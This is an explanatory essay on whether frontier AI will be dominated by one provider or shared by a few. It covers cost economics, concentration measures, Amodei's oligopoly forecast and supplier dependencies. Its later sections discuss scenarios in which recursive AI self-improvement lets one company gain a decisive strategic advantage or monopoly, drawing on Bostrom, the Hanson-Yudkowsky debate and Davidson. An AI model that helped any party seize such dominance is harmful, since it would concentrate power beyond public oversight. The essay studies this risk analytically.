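# One dominant AI provider or several, and how far the physical world limits a digital intelligence

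## The two questions and the economics they rest on

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models, which are programs that learn from text and other data to write, reason, code and carry out long tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, and providers are the companies that build them and sell access to them. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether one, a few or many providers will remain at the top. They also disagree about how quickly an intelligence that exists only as software could use its abilities to gain power over factories, laboratories, goods and land.

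Both disputes bear on whether a company that leads in AI could turn its lead into lasting economic power before others catch up. That depends on how long the lead lasts, which is the subject of arguments about market structure, and on how long the conversion takes, which is the subject of arguments about robots, construction and experiments. If rivals need one year to match the leader's best model, but the leader needs five years to turn that model into factories, mines or patented drugs that would go on earning after the model had become ordinary, the lead runs out four years too soon. If the numbers were reversed, the leader would have the assets long before anyone could compete for them. The two durations can affect each other, since a leader may spend its early profits on staying ahead, or buy existing factories instead of building new ones.

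### Three meanings of "dominant"

People who call an AI company dominant may mean that it has the best model, has the largest sales, or controls a large part of the economy. A small laboratory could build the best model and sell it to almost nobody. A software company could outsell that laboratory by including a weaker model with its word processor at no extra charge. Neither would control much of the economy.

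Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic analysis of the market for AI models, write that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in 2023. At the end of that year, OpenAI took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft took another 30 percent with products that ran on the same models. Yet the whole market was worth about $3 billion, or 0.003 percent of a $100 trillion world economy.

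By late 2026, the company with the largest sales no longer clearly had the best model. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, by the technology commentator Parekh (2026), put the two companies' best public models level, at about 174 on the research group Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic's revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion, while OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion. Anthropic's sales had first passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of that year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).

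Even the sales ranking is less certain than it looks. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (Dong Jing (董静), 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that Anthropic counts the full value of what customers buy through cloud partners such as Amazon, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of those sales. Investors who tried to compare the two companies on the same basis concluded that they lacked the information. A fast-growing company's run rate is also well above the revenue it books in a year. OpenAI, for example, expected about $35 billion for 2026 as a whole. The reported figures can also be wrong. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion, after earlier reports of about $70 billion.

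None of these sums comes near dominance over the economy. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimated in August that Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the world economy. They calculated that if this revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, but they call the extrapolation very naive and use it only to show how unusual the present growth is. Even sales on that scale would not necessarily give a company control, because it could earn enormous fees from software that runs other people's factories while the owners kept the right to replace it.

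### Costly to build, cheap to copy

Economists divide a firm's costs into fixed cost, which stays the same however much the firm sells, and marginal cost, the expense of supplying one more unit. For a model the main fixed cost is training, the long computation that sets the model's internal numbers, or parameters. The marginal cost is the chip time and electricity for answering one more request. If training costs *F*, each unit of use costs *c*, and customers buy *q* units, then

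average cost = *F* / *q* + *c*.

Suppose a provider spends $1 billion on training and $2 on each unit of use. Its average cost is $12 a unit if it sells 100 million units, $3 at one billion and $2.10 at ten billion. The average falls toward $2 as the training cost is spread over more units. The same trained system can also check computer code, edit a letter or plan a holiday, so many kinds of customer share the training cost. Economists call this economies of scope.

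Copying the file of parameters costs almost nothing, but running the copy costs much more. A word processor, by contrast, runs on a machine the customer has already paid for. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and they note that many observers in 2024 thought the leading providers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly total does not separate training from running, so it does not measure *F* alone.

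Long contracts make fixed and variable costs even harder to tell apart. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). When a company must pay for capacity whether or not it has customers for it, that spending is much like a fixed cost.

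### What lets one firm take a market, and what stops it

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. The usual example is water, because a second set of pipes under the same streets would roughly double the cost of the network without supplying any more water. In the invented case above, one provider can serve a billion units for $3 billion, while two providers that each train their own model need $4 billion. At ten billion units, the totals are $21 billion and $22 billion, so the duplicated training adds less than 5 percent. The tendency toward monopoly therefore depends on how large the training cost is relative to the size of the market.

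The number of providers a market can support also depends on margins. If rival models are interchangeable and providers compete only on price, the price falls toward the marginal cost of $2 and nobody recovers the cost of training. If providers can instead charge $3 above marginal cost, a billion units yields $3 billion, enough to pay for three training runs. If a competitive model comes to cost $3 billion and the market stays the same size, that money pays for only one. If the market also triples, it can again pay for three. Korinek and Vipra describe these opposing effects, and in 2024 they thought it unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would rise faster. That is still unclear from the figures since then. Spending on generative AI has grown more than sixtyfold, from about $3 billion in 2023 to an annual rate near $200 billion, by an estimate that You and Bye quote.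 Anthropic's computing bill has grown about ninetyfold, but Anthropic was a small player in 2023, so its growth overstates the rise in the cost of competing.

Network effects arise when a product, such as a messaging app, becomes more useful to each user as others join. Korinek and Vipra consider these effects much weaker for AI models than for social networks, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up. Users can also benefit one another indirectly, when their conversations become training data and improve the model. Korinek and Vipra do not think this data is the main source of better models, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans in which firms that lag can even benefit if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

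Market tipping is a process in which a small lead attracts customers or data that enlarge it, until one firm has most of the market. For example, if two websites offer second-hand goods, sellers list where the buyers are and buyers look where the listings are, so eventually one site is empty. A market with fierce competition today can still tip later. Korinek and Vipra recall that many digital platforms of the early 2000s went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few survivors. Firms had entered because they hoped to be among those survivors.

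Switching costs are the money, time and trouble of changing supplier. Moving to a new bank means redirecting a salary and a dozen regular payments, so people stay with banks they dislike. Switching chatbots can be as easy as opening another browser tab. A company that has given AI agents access to its internal systems has more to undo. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warns that security concerns could raise the cost of switching as agents become more integrated into such systems. There are signs that customers still switch. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. This is consistent with low switching costs,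 but it is weak evidence because it covers only one quarter and the slowdown has several possible causes.

A market is contestable if entry and switching are easy enough to discipline even a large incumbent. For example, the only coach company running between two towns will keep its fares moderate if another company could start service there next week. Korinek and Vipra give the example of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and whose Grok model ranked among the top three within 17 months. They add that the market is contestable only for someone willing to spend the amounts required.

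The coach example also assumes that the newcomer can drive the coach away again if the route does not pay. An AI company cannot recover the money it spends on a failed training run, but if it owns the chips, it can rent them to somebody else. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now the owner of xAI, rents its Colossus computing clusters to Anthropic.

### A measure of concentration

The usual summary of how few firms share a market is the concentration index, or HHI, short for Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. It is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is

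40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and one with very many small firms scores near zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader here contributes more than half of the index with 40 percent of sales. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the rules American agencies use to review mergers, sets the threshold for a "highly concentrated" market at 1,800. Five equal firms score 2,000, above the threshold, and six score 1,667. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. The guidelines date from December 2023, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) confirms that they still shape merger review.

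An oligopoly, a market supplied by a few firms each large enough to affect the price, will nearly always score above 1,800 on the index. The index is therefore more useful for showing that a market has few sellers than for predicting whether one of them will win. It also counts only sales, so it can miss the influence of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer publishes for others to run and modify. Such a model may hold down everyone's prices and still have a market share of zero, because its developer need not charge for it.

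### The supply chain and the providers

A model reaches its users through four layers of industry. The OECD counts data as a fifth layer because companies own some of the most useful collections and can refuse to share them.

| Layer | What it supplies | Examples | What favours large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium | High fixed costs, long development times, software written for one design |
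| Cloud | Data centres that rent out computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Heavy capital spending, customers' reluctance to move |
| Models | Trained systems and access to them | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Training costs, data from users, models that help improve their successors |
| Applications | Products for the final user | Chatbots, coding tools, office software | Network effects, default settings, bundling |

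Concentration varies considerably between layers and is highest toward the top of the table. In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes the GPT series and ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. xAI, which makes Grok, is behind them. So are several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have published the weights of many of their models. Parekh calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. That description fits revenue and valuations better than it fits models, because Google's AI business is part of a much larger company and has no separate market value. In November, Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to sell shares to the public (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), and its published accounts should make some of these comparisons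 easier.

The layers overlap, and the same companies can be one another's suppliers, owners and rivals. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, lists three supply agreements. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, one of its large shareholders. An April 2026 agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom will supply it with Google chips that draw about 3.5 gigawatts of power between 2027 and 2031, although Anthropic's Claude competes with Google's Gemini. It also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its clusters, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. A company with the best model may thus depend on computing power from firms that would like to replace it.

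### What a digital intelligence can reach

The same dependence extends beyond computing. A digital intelligence here means software that acts through people, and through networks, money and machines that others own. It can order parts through a company's purchasing account, send a technician instructions for an experiment, or steer a robot arm over a network. Somebody else owns the account, employs the technician and can unplug the robot. Any of these people can be slow, ask for more money or refuse. Korinek and Vipra make a similar reservation when they imagine models able to do any work at all: the models would still need hardware, and would do only the work that people let them do. In that scenario, they write, the market for models "would be the entire economy", and one company might finally have the best model, the largest sales and economic control. Unlike the software, the company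 behind it can own land and sign contracts, but it still has to buy or build what it does not have.

There are roughly five views on the two questions taken together. Some people expect a few providers to go on competing, because training costs keep most firms out while a growing market pays for several. Others think one provider will get far ahead once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, perhaps far enough to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A third group expects capability to spread through published models, imitation and staff changing employers, so that no provider keeps control of it. Many who study production and earlier technologies hold that factories, experiments, permits and supply chains will limit the pace of change however clever the software becomes. Some forecasters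 disagree, arguing that enough machine intelligence would find faster ways to build, and that robots that help make more robots could expand physical industry within years.

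## The case for a few competing providers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to become an industry of "three, maybe four" companies, much like cloud computing. He explained why in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that monopolies such as Facebook's come from network effects, which he thinks matter little in AI, whereas very high entry costs lead to a small group of firms with moderate profits. A company entering cloud computing might need $100 billion and the incumbents' skills, and its arrival would reduce the profits that attracted it. Amodei also thinks Claude, GPT and Gemini differ from one another more than cloud services do, even in the kinds of code they write well, so customers have reasons besides price to choose among them.

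Amodei has an interest in predicting several profitable providers. A market with several firms worries antitrust authorities less than a monopoly does, and he joked that his lawyers never want him to say "monopoly". Steady profits also appeal to investors, and Anthropic sold them shares nine months later. But his argument does not depend on trusting him. He has to explain why the market will support more than one frontier provider but not many.

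### What a newcomer has to buy

Korinek and Vipra, who give the more careful account of entry costs, name computing, data and talent as the main inputs. By an estimate they cite, spending on computing for the largest training runs has roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and if that continued, a single model would cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Companies such as Google and Meta can train on data from their own platforms, while other sources are closing. By one count they cite, 79 percent of American news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect text. Researchers want to work with plenty of computing and other good researchers, so a newcomer usually has to pay them extra to leave a leading company.

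Money for chips can partly make up for a shortage of researchers and data, because it attracts researchers and pays for synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate. A rich newcomer can therefore still enter the market, as xAI did, but few newcomers are that rich.

Network effects, which would favor a single provider, look even weaker than they did in 2024. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a law review essay (Goldstein and Salib 2026), points to the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and learns from the attempts that succeed. A company with few users can build good environments if it has good engineers, so a large user base no longer guarantees better training material. User feedback is still useful, though. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic improved its coding tool, Claude Code, with quick feedback from its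 own programmers and later from millions of customers.

The leading companies' models were also close in quality when Korinek and Vipra compared them. In November 2024, users shown answers from the first- and fourth-ranked companies' models side by side would have preferred the first company's about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Korinek and Vipra thought competition was fierce, but they did not conclude that a stable oligopoly would follow. They thought the market might still tip toward one dominant provider, or that large technology companies might absorb or control the independent ones.

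### How many firms a market can pay for

Amodei told Patel that a small number of firms would reach a Cournot equilibrium. In Cournot's model, each firm decides how much to produce based on what it expects the others to produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers take everything produced. The assumption that firms choose quantities before the price settles suits AI fairly well, because providers order computing capacity a year or two before they can sell its output.

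Suppose the price is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is the firms' total output, and each unit costs 10 to supply. If the other firms produce *R* in total, a firm that produces *q* earns (90 − *R* − *q*) × *q*, which is highest when *q* = (90 − *R*)/2. When *N* identical firms all do this, each produces 90/(*N* + 1) units. The price is then 10 + 90/(*N* + 1), and each firm's profit before fixed cost is the square of its output.

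| Firms | Price | Profit per firm before fixed cost | After a fixed cost of 300 | After a fixed cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,725 | 1,025 |
| 2 | 40 | 900 | 600 | −100 |
| 3 | 32.50 | 506 | 206 | −494 |
| 4 | 28 | 324 | 24 | −676 |
| 5 | 25 | 225 | −75 | −775 |

If training a model costs 300, the market has room for four firms, and a fifth would make all five lose money. If training costs 1,000, there is room for only one. Even with four firms, customers pay 28 for something that costs 10 to supply, so firms stop entering while the price is still far above unit cost.

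Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, objected that firms usually set prices, not quantities. Suppose two firms sell identical products and each could serve the whole market. If one charges 32.50, the other can charge 32 and take every customer, and the undercutting continues until both charge 10 and neither earns anything toward its fixed cost. A company that foresees this will stay out of the market. So the most intense price competition may leave a single firm, which then charges 55. On the oligopoly view, several firms can survive because they compete less intensely than this.

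Korinek and Vipra thought that AI prices in 2024 were close to Bertrand's case. Anthropic's prices have since moved far from it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article about the company's share prospectus, reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026 and a cost of $2.4 billion for the computing that served customers. Anthropic took in nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent on answering requests. Real differences between models could explain that margin, but so could a general shortage of computing capacity, in which case the margin may shrink when more data centres open.

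### When the fixed cost grows with the market

In the table, the fixed cost stays the same whatever the firms do. That is reasonable for bakeries, because an oven costs about as much in a large town as in a small one, and a large town has more bakeries. City newspapers are different. A paper with more potential readers can afford more reporters, and its rivals must then hire more too or lose readers. A larger city may therefore get better newspapers without getting many more of them.

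John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), an influential book on industrial economics, generalises the contrast. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Sutton calls it exogenous when technology fixes the amount, as with the oven, and endogenous when firms choose how much to spend to attract customers, usually on advertising or research.

In the Cournot example, if the number of customers quadruples, each firm's profit before fixed cost quadruples too. If the fixed cost stays at 300, the market then has room for nine firms instead of four. But if competition over quality raises the fixed cost to 1,200, all the extra revenue goes into better products and the market has room for only four firms again.

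Tests in ordinary industries have mostly supported Sutton. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found that the minimum level of concentration was higher in markets with endogenous sunk costs and fell more slowly as those markets grew. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Román, 2010) found the same contrast in Chile. In retail trades with little reason to advertise, larger markets were less concentrated. Among supermarkets, which probably advertise more, concentration did not vary with market size.

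Frontier AI looks like a case of endogenous sunk costs, since how much a company must spend on its next model depends on what its rivals spend rather than on a fixed technical requirement. Korinek and Vipra named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic as the four leading companies in November 2024. The market has since grown many times over, but no new company has joined the leaders, and xAI has fallen behind. Some other developers had already given up by 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think these start-ups had realised that the market could support fewer and fewer developers as costs rose.

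Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about costs. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion, and infer that fixed costs are too small to keep rivals out. But one training run is only part of what a frontier company spends. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a leaked financial statement put OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to heavy investment in research and growth. In Sutton's terms, that investment is the fixed cost, because a company that stopped making it would soon have an inferior model. Their comparison works much better for a company content to stay some months behind the frontier, and much of the case for wide diffusion depends on that strategy.

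Sutton's theory sets a lower limit on market concentration, and a monopoly satisfies that limit as well as an oligopoly does. The theory therefore helps explain why there are few frontier providers, but it does not explain why there should be three or four rather than one.

### Buying computing before demand is known

Amodei's other main argument concerns the second of these. He gave Patel hypothetical figures for a typical provider. The company pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half the computing to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models. Before other expenses, its profit is $50 billion.

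The company has to order the computing before it knows how much customers will want. If demand turns out lower and uses only $30 billion of the capacity, revenue at the same prices is $90 billion. The company loses $10 billion, although it has $70 billion of computing left for research. If demand uses $70 billion of the capacity, revenue is $210 billion and profit is $110 billion, but research gets only $30 billion of computing. In Amodei's view, profits in this industry mostly come from underestimating demand, and losses from overestimating it.

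Patel asked why a company that believed in rapid progress would not put far more than half of its computing into research. Amodei replied that the returns diminish. Models improve roughly with the logarithm of the computing that goes into them, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing by the same factor. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by only 1.4, and he thought the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or paying engineers. If he is right, a company that outspends its rivals by 40 percent does not get a model that is 40 percent better. It could still win a lot of business if customers strongly prefer the best model, even when that model is only slightly better.

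Anthropic's real accounts look rather different from the example. In the first half of 2026, by Kahn's figures, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, about four times what it spent on serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its operating profit for the same months at $1.62 billion, or 10 percent of revenue, excluding share-based pay and some paper losses. So the margin on serving customers was much larger than Amodei had supposed, and most of it went into the next models, roughly as Sutton's theory predicts.

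Amodei's argument about buying computing rests on the danger of guessing too high. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold each year. Another two years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company would have had to order capacity for that revenue almost immediately, and Amodei put the bill at $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company. If growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. A company that orders too little survives, but it has to turn customers away or slow its research.

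This is why no provider can easily buy up all the computing. Amodei estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and might add 300 in 2029, and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year. To take the whole 2029 supply, a company would have to promise $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, long before it knew whether its customers would pay that much. Its rivals could buy only what they could afford and, if that company's bet failed, take over the capacity afterwards. Patel objected that the extra computing would matter a great deal if a competitor bought it. Amodei agreed that it would help somewhat, but answered that the competitor might go bankrupt before it could benefit.

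Bold investment has worked out better since February than that answer suggests. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, close to the tenfold path that Amodei had been reluctant to bet on. Anthropic has also become bolder, with purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion. Tully, who counted $630 billion in the original prospectus, reports that the company cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount. Most of its customers, however, can cut their use or leave at short notice, and according to Kahn, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service as of June. The risk Amodei described therefore remains, with more money at stake.

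The risk is also smaller for some companies than for others. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, lists the capital spending that larger companies planned for 2026: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, and up to $135 billion at Meta. These companies have other large businesses, so they could survive a mistake that would bankrupt a company that sells only AI. Access to investors also helps. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the race to list shares as a contest for chips, data centres and staff. Tully expected Anthropic's share sale to lift its reserves well above $200 billion. Fear of bankruptcy limits each provider's spending in proportion to its revenue and savings, so if one provider's revenue pulled far ahead, it could safely order much more computing than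 the rest.

### Profits that depend on progress

Patel's strongest objection was that a provider's margin depends on how good the alternatives are. He said that a company that stopped training new models would make money for about two months, then lose its margin because it would no longer have the best model. If he is right, the profits Amodei describes would require progress to continue forever.

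Amodei disagreed. He described a model that costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. It earns $2 billion over its life, but the company still loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next one. He expects these losses to end. Computing for AI has been growing about threefold a year, while he thinks the economy might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year even with advanced AI, so training costs must eventually level off. Each model would then cost about as much as the last, and the company could keep the $2 billion. He pointed out that cloud companies already make steady profits from services that differ very little.

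The cloud comparison resolves only part of the objection. Once training costs level off, the leading models will probably become more alike and followers will have time to catch up, so the margins from having a better model should shrink just when Amodei expects profits to settle. The capacity to run models for millions of customers would remain scarce. That scarcity could well support three or four moderately profitable firms, but they might be Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own the data centres, while companies that train models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, earn much less.

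Amodei himself raised a further difficulty. If AI models can build other AI models, the ability to make them might spread through the whole economy and leave nobody protected from competition. He placed this well after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches the best human experts in most fields and runs in very many copies. Patel thought it might come sooner, because AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which would then be plentiful, and because new methods already spread quickly between companies.

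The concession may go too far. Amodei named two barriers to entry, capital and expertise, and models that do research would remove only the need for expertise. A newcomer would still have to pay for experiments and training runs, and Anthropic's research computing alone cost $9.7 billion in six months. The company with the most computing could also run the most AI researchers. Korinek and Vipra reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Amodei, that a company with better internal models might improve its next model faster and leave the others behind. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this kind of self-improvement the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic is trying to change the industry conditions behind Amodei's forecast of three or four firms.

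### Suppliers that are also rivals

The number of providers could also fall through vertical foreclosure, in which a company that controls something its competitors need refuses to supply it, or supplies a worse version. For example, a railway that also owned a coal mine could give other mines slow trains. This can happen when one company owns several stages of production, which is called vertical integration. Vertical integration can also lower prices by removing one seller's mark-up. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge both effects, and worry about foreclosure because so many AI providers depend on a few cloud companies.

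Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when foreclosure would pay. In his model a provider sells access to its AI and also sells its own application, such as a coding tool, in competition with companies that build on the same AI. It can give those companies slower service, shorter limits on text or fewer features. It gains from doing so when

*α* × *m* × *s*₀ × (1 − *s*₀ + *s*) > *p* × *ρ* × *η* / *q*.

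The left side measures the sales that the provider's application, with market share *s*₀, wins from its rivals, which each have share *s*. It grows with *α*, the share of an application's quality that comes from the underlying AI, and with *m*, the provider's profit margin on its own application. The right side measures lost access fees. It grows with the fee *p*, with the probability *ρ* that a rival buys access, and with *η*, how sensitive that choice is to the quality of service *q*.

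Suppose that *α* is 0.6, *m* is 1.43, *s*₀ is 30 percent and *s* is 10 percent. The left side is then about 0.21. If *p* is 0.2, *ρ* and *q* are both 0.8 and *η* is 1, the right side is 0.20, so the provider gains slightly by giving rivals worse service. If the rivals are twice as ready to leave, the right side doubles and the provider does better by treating them well.

Besanson adds that a provider can also reserve its strongest model for chosen partners while leaving its ordinary service unchanged. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to a restricted group in April 2026. He expects the resulting advantage to last longer because competition among ordinary models does not reduce it. He estimates, from rough judgment rather than measurement, that the incentive to foreclose is highest at Google and OpenAI, and elevated at Anthropic in coding tools, where Claude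 Code competes with products built on Claude.

His model has only one provider, and he notes that software that sends requests to the cheapest or best provider would weaken the incentive. Moreover, the harm falls on companies that make applications, so having fewer independent coding tools would make Anthropic or OpenAI larger without reducing the number of companies that build frontier models.

Cloud companies could reduce that number by shutting out competing AI developers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about 81 percent of OpenAI's direct cost of serving customers in 2025 went to Microsoft, as did nearly half of its total costs. Microsoft was also an investor in OpenAI and was developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI, yet OpenAI is still one of the two or three leading providers.

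Anthropic similarly depends on SpaceX, which could withdraw its clusters at 90 days' notice. InterCapital reports that the contract otherwise runs until May 2029. At the full rate, the rent is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a third of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX could withdraw this capacity much faster than anyone could build a replacement. But it would lose $15 billion a year in rent, and OpenAI or Google might gain more of Anthropic's customers than xAI would. Alphabet and Amazon have a further reason to keep supplying Anthropic because they own shares in it.

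## The case for one provider pulling away

Amodei's forecast treats AI as an industry with high fixed costs, much like cloud computing. People who expect a single winner reply that AI, unlike cloud computing, can do the work of making better AI. A better model may also be a better AI researcher, and the company that trained it can put as many copies to work on the next model as its chips can run. If this effect is strong enough, the leader improves faster than the companies behind it, and its lead widens even if customers can switch whenever they like and network effects are weak.

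### A leap by one project or by everyone

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of a single winner to a wide audience. Bostrom calls a lead that would allow world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A project has this advantage if it could dominate the world, whether or not it chooses to, so even a laboratory with no customers could qualify. A common example is the Manhattan Project, because for a few years only the United States had atomic bombs. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, found it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world with them, but thought this would have been hard for any small group involved. An AI company is in a similar position to such a group, since it operates inside a state that has far more force.

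*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects exchanges, beginning in 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one project or a whole economy would make the leap in AI. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had built the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing by 1968, partly to help them develop further tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later, and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders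 and users.

Yudkowsky thought AI would escape this limit. Writing and science made people more productive, but they didn't change the human brain, which did the inventing. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the inventor too, and each improvement could make the next one easier to find. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, though he said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

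According to *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Hanson doubted that one AI system could grow much faster than everything else, though he did not deny that an economy run by AI would grow faster than today's. He pointed to three earlier jumps in the speed of growth. The first humans displaced their competitors almost completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking over land and half by their neighbours copying them. In the Industrial Revolution, northern Europe gained a great deal, but its regions needed one another's goods and others could copy their methods. Hanson thought the advantage of being first had shrunk each time mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects in 2011 behaved more like separate species than like trading partners, because they wrote their own code and used little of what other projects had learned.

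In a later book, *The Age of Em*, Hanson compared the one-team scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's fifteen reasons for doubting the scenario. Two of them are that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research and that few advances come from lone geniuses.

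Hanson has so far been right about how people would build powerful AI. The leading models come from companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on chips, and no small team with a secret design has overtaken them. But a company of that size needs a much smaller leap to pull away than a small team would. In the discussion that Grace led, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a team with a $1 billion budget would produce only a modest fraction of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. Anthropic's revenue would still have to grow about 1,200-fold from its October rate to match the world economy. Christiano thought the more realistic danger was a sudden change in what resources are worth. If the ability to do AI research became the most valuable thing in the economy, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. He thought this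 unlikely, and much less dangerous if people saw the change coming.

### From a head start to a monopoly

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative, describes how an established company could turn a short lead into a monopoly. The company starts by automating AI research before anyone else does, which brings a burst of better algorithms. Amodei's point about diminishing returns applies less here, because he was talking about buying more chips, and a better algorithm lets a company do more with all the chips it already has.

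The burst might last only until a rival automates its own research, so the leader has to use the time to secure a more lasting advantage. Davidson suggests it could buy the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Investors would give it money because its demonstrations would be far more impressive than anyone else's, and it could also afford to outbid its rivals. If a year's use of a data centre costs $10 billion and earns an ordinary provider $12 billion, a leader whose algorithms get three times as much out of the same chips might earn up to $36 billion. It could then offer $20 billion for the year's use, which no rival could match without a loss.

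This is the best answer to Amodei's claim that nobody can afford to buy up all the computing. He assumed that a provider would be guessing at future demand, with a model not much better than its rivals'. A company with a clear lead would be guessing less, and lenders would take more of the risk. But it would still need sellers. Google designs its own chips and competes at the frontier, and long contracts already commit much of the capacity that others will build over the next few years. A leader would have to persuade its competitors to sell the computing capacity that is their only means of staying competitive, perhaps at a price that reflected this.

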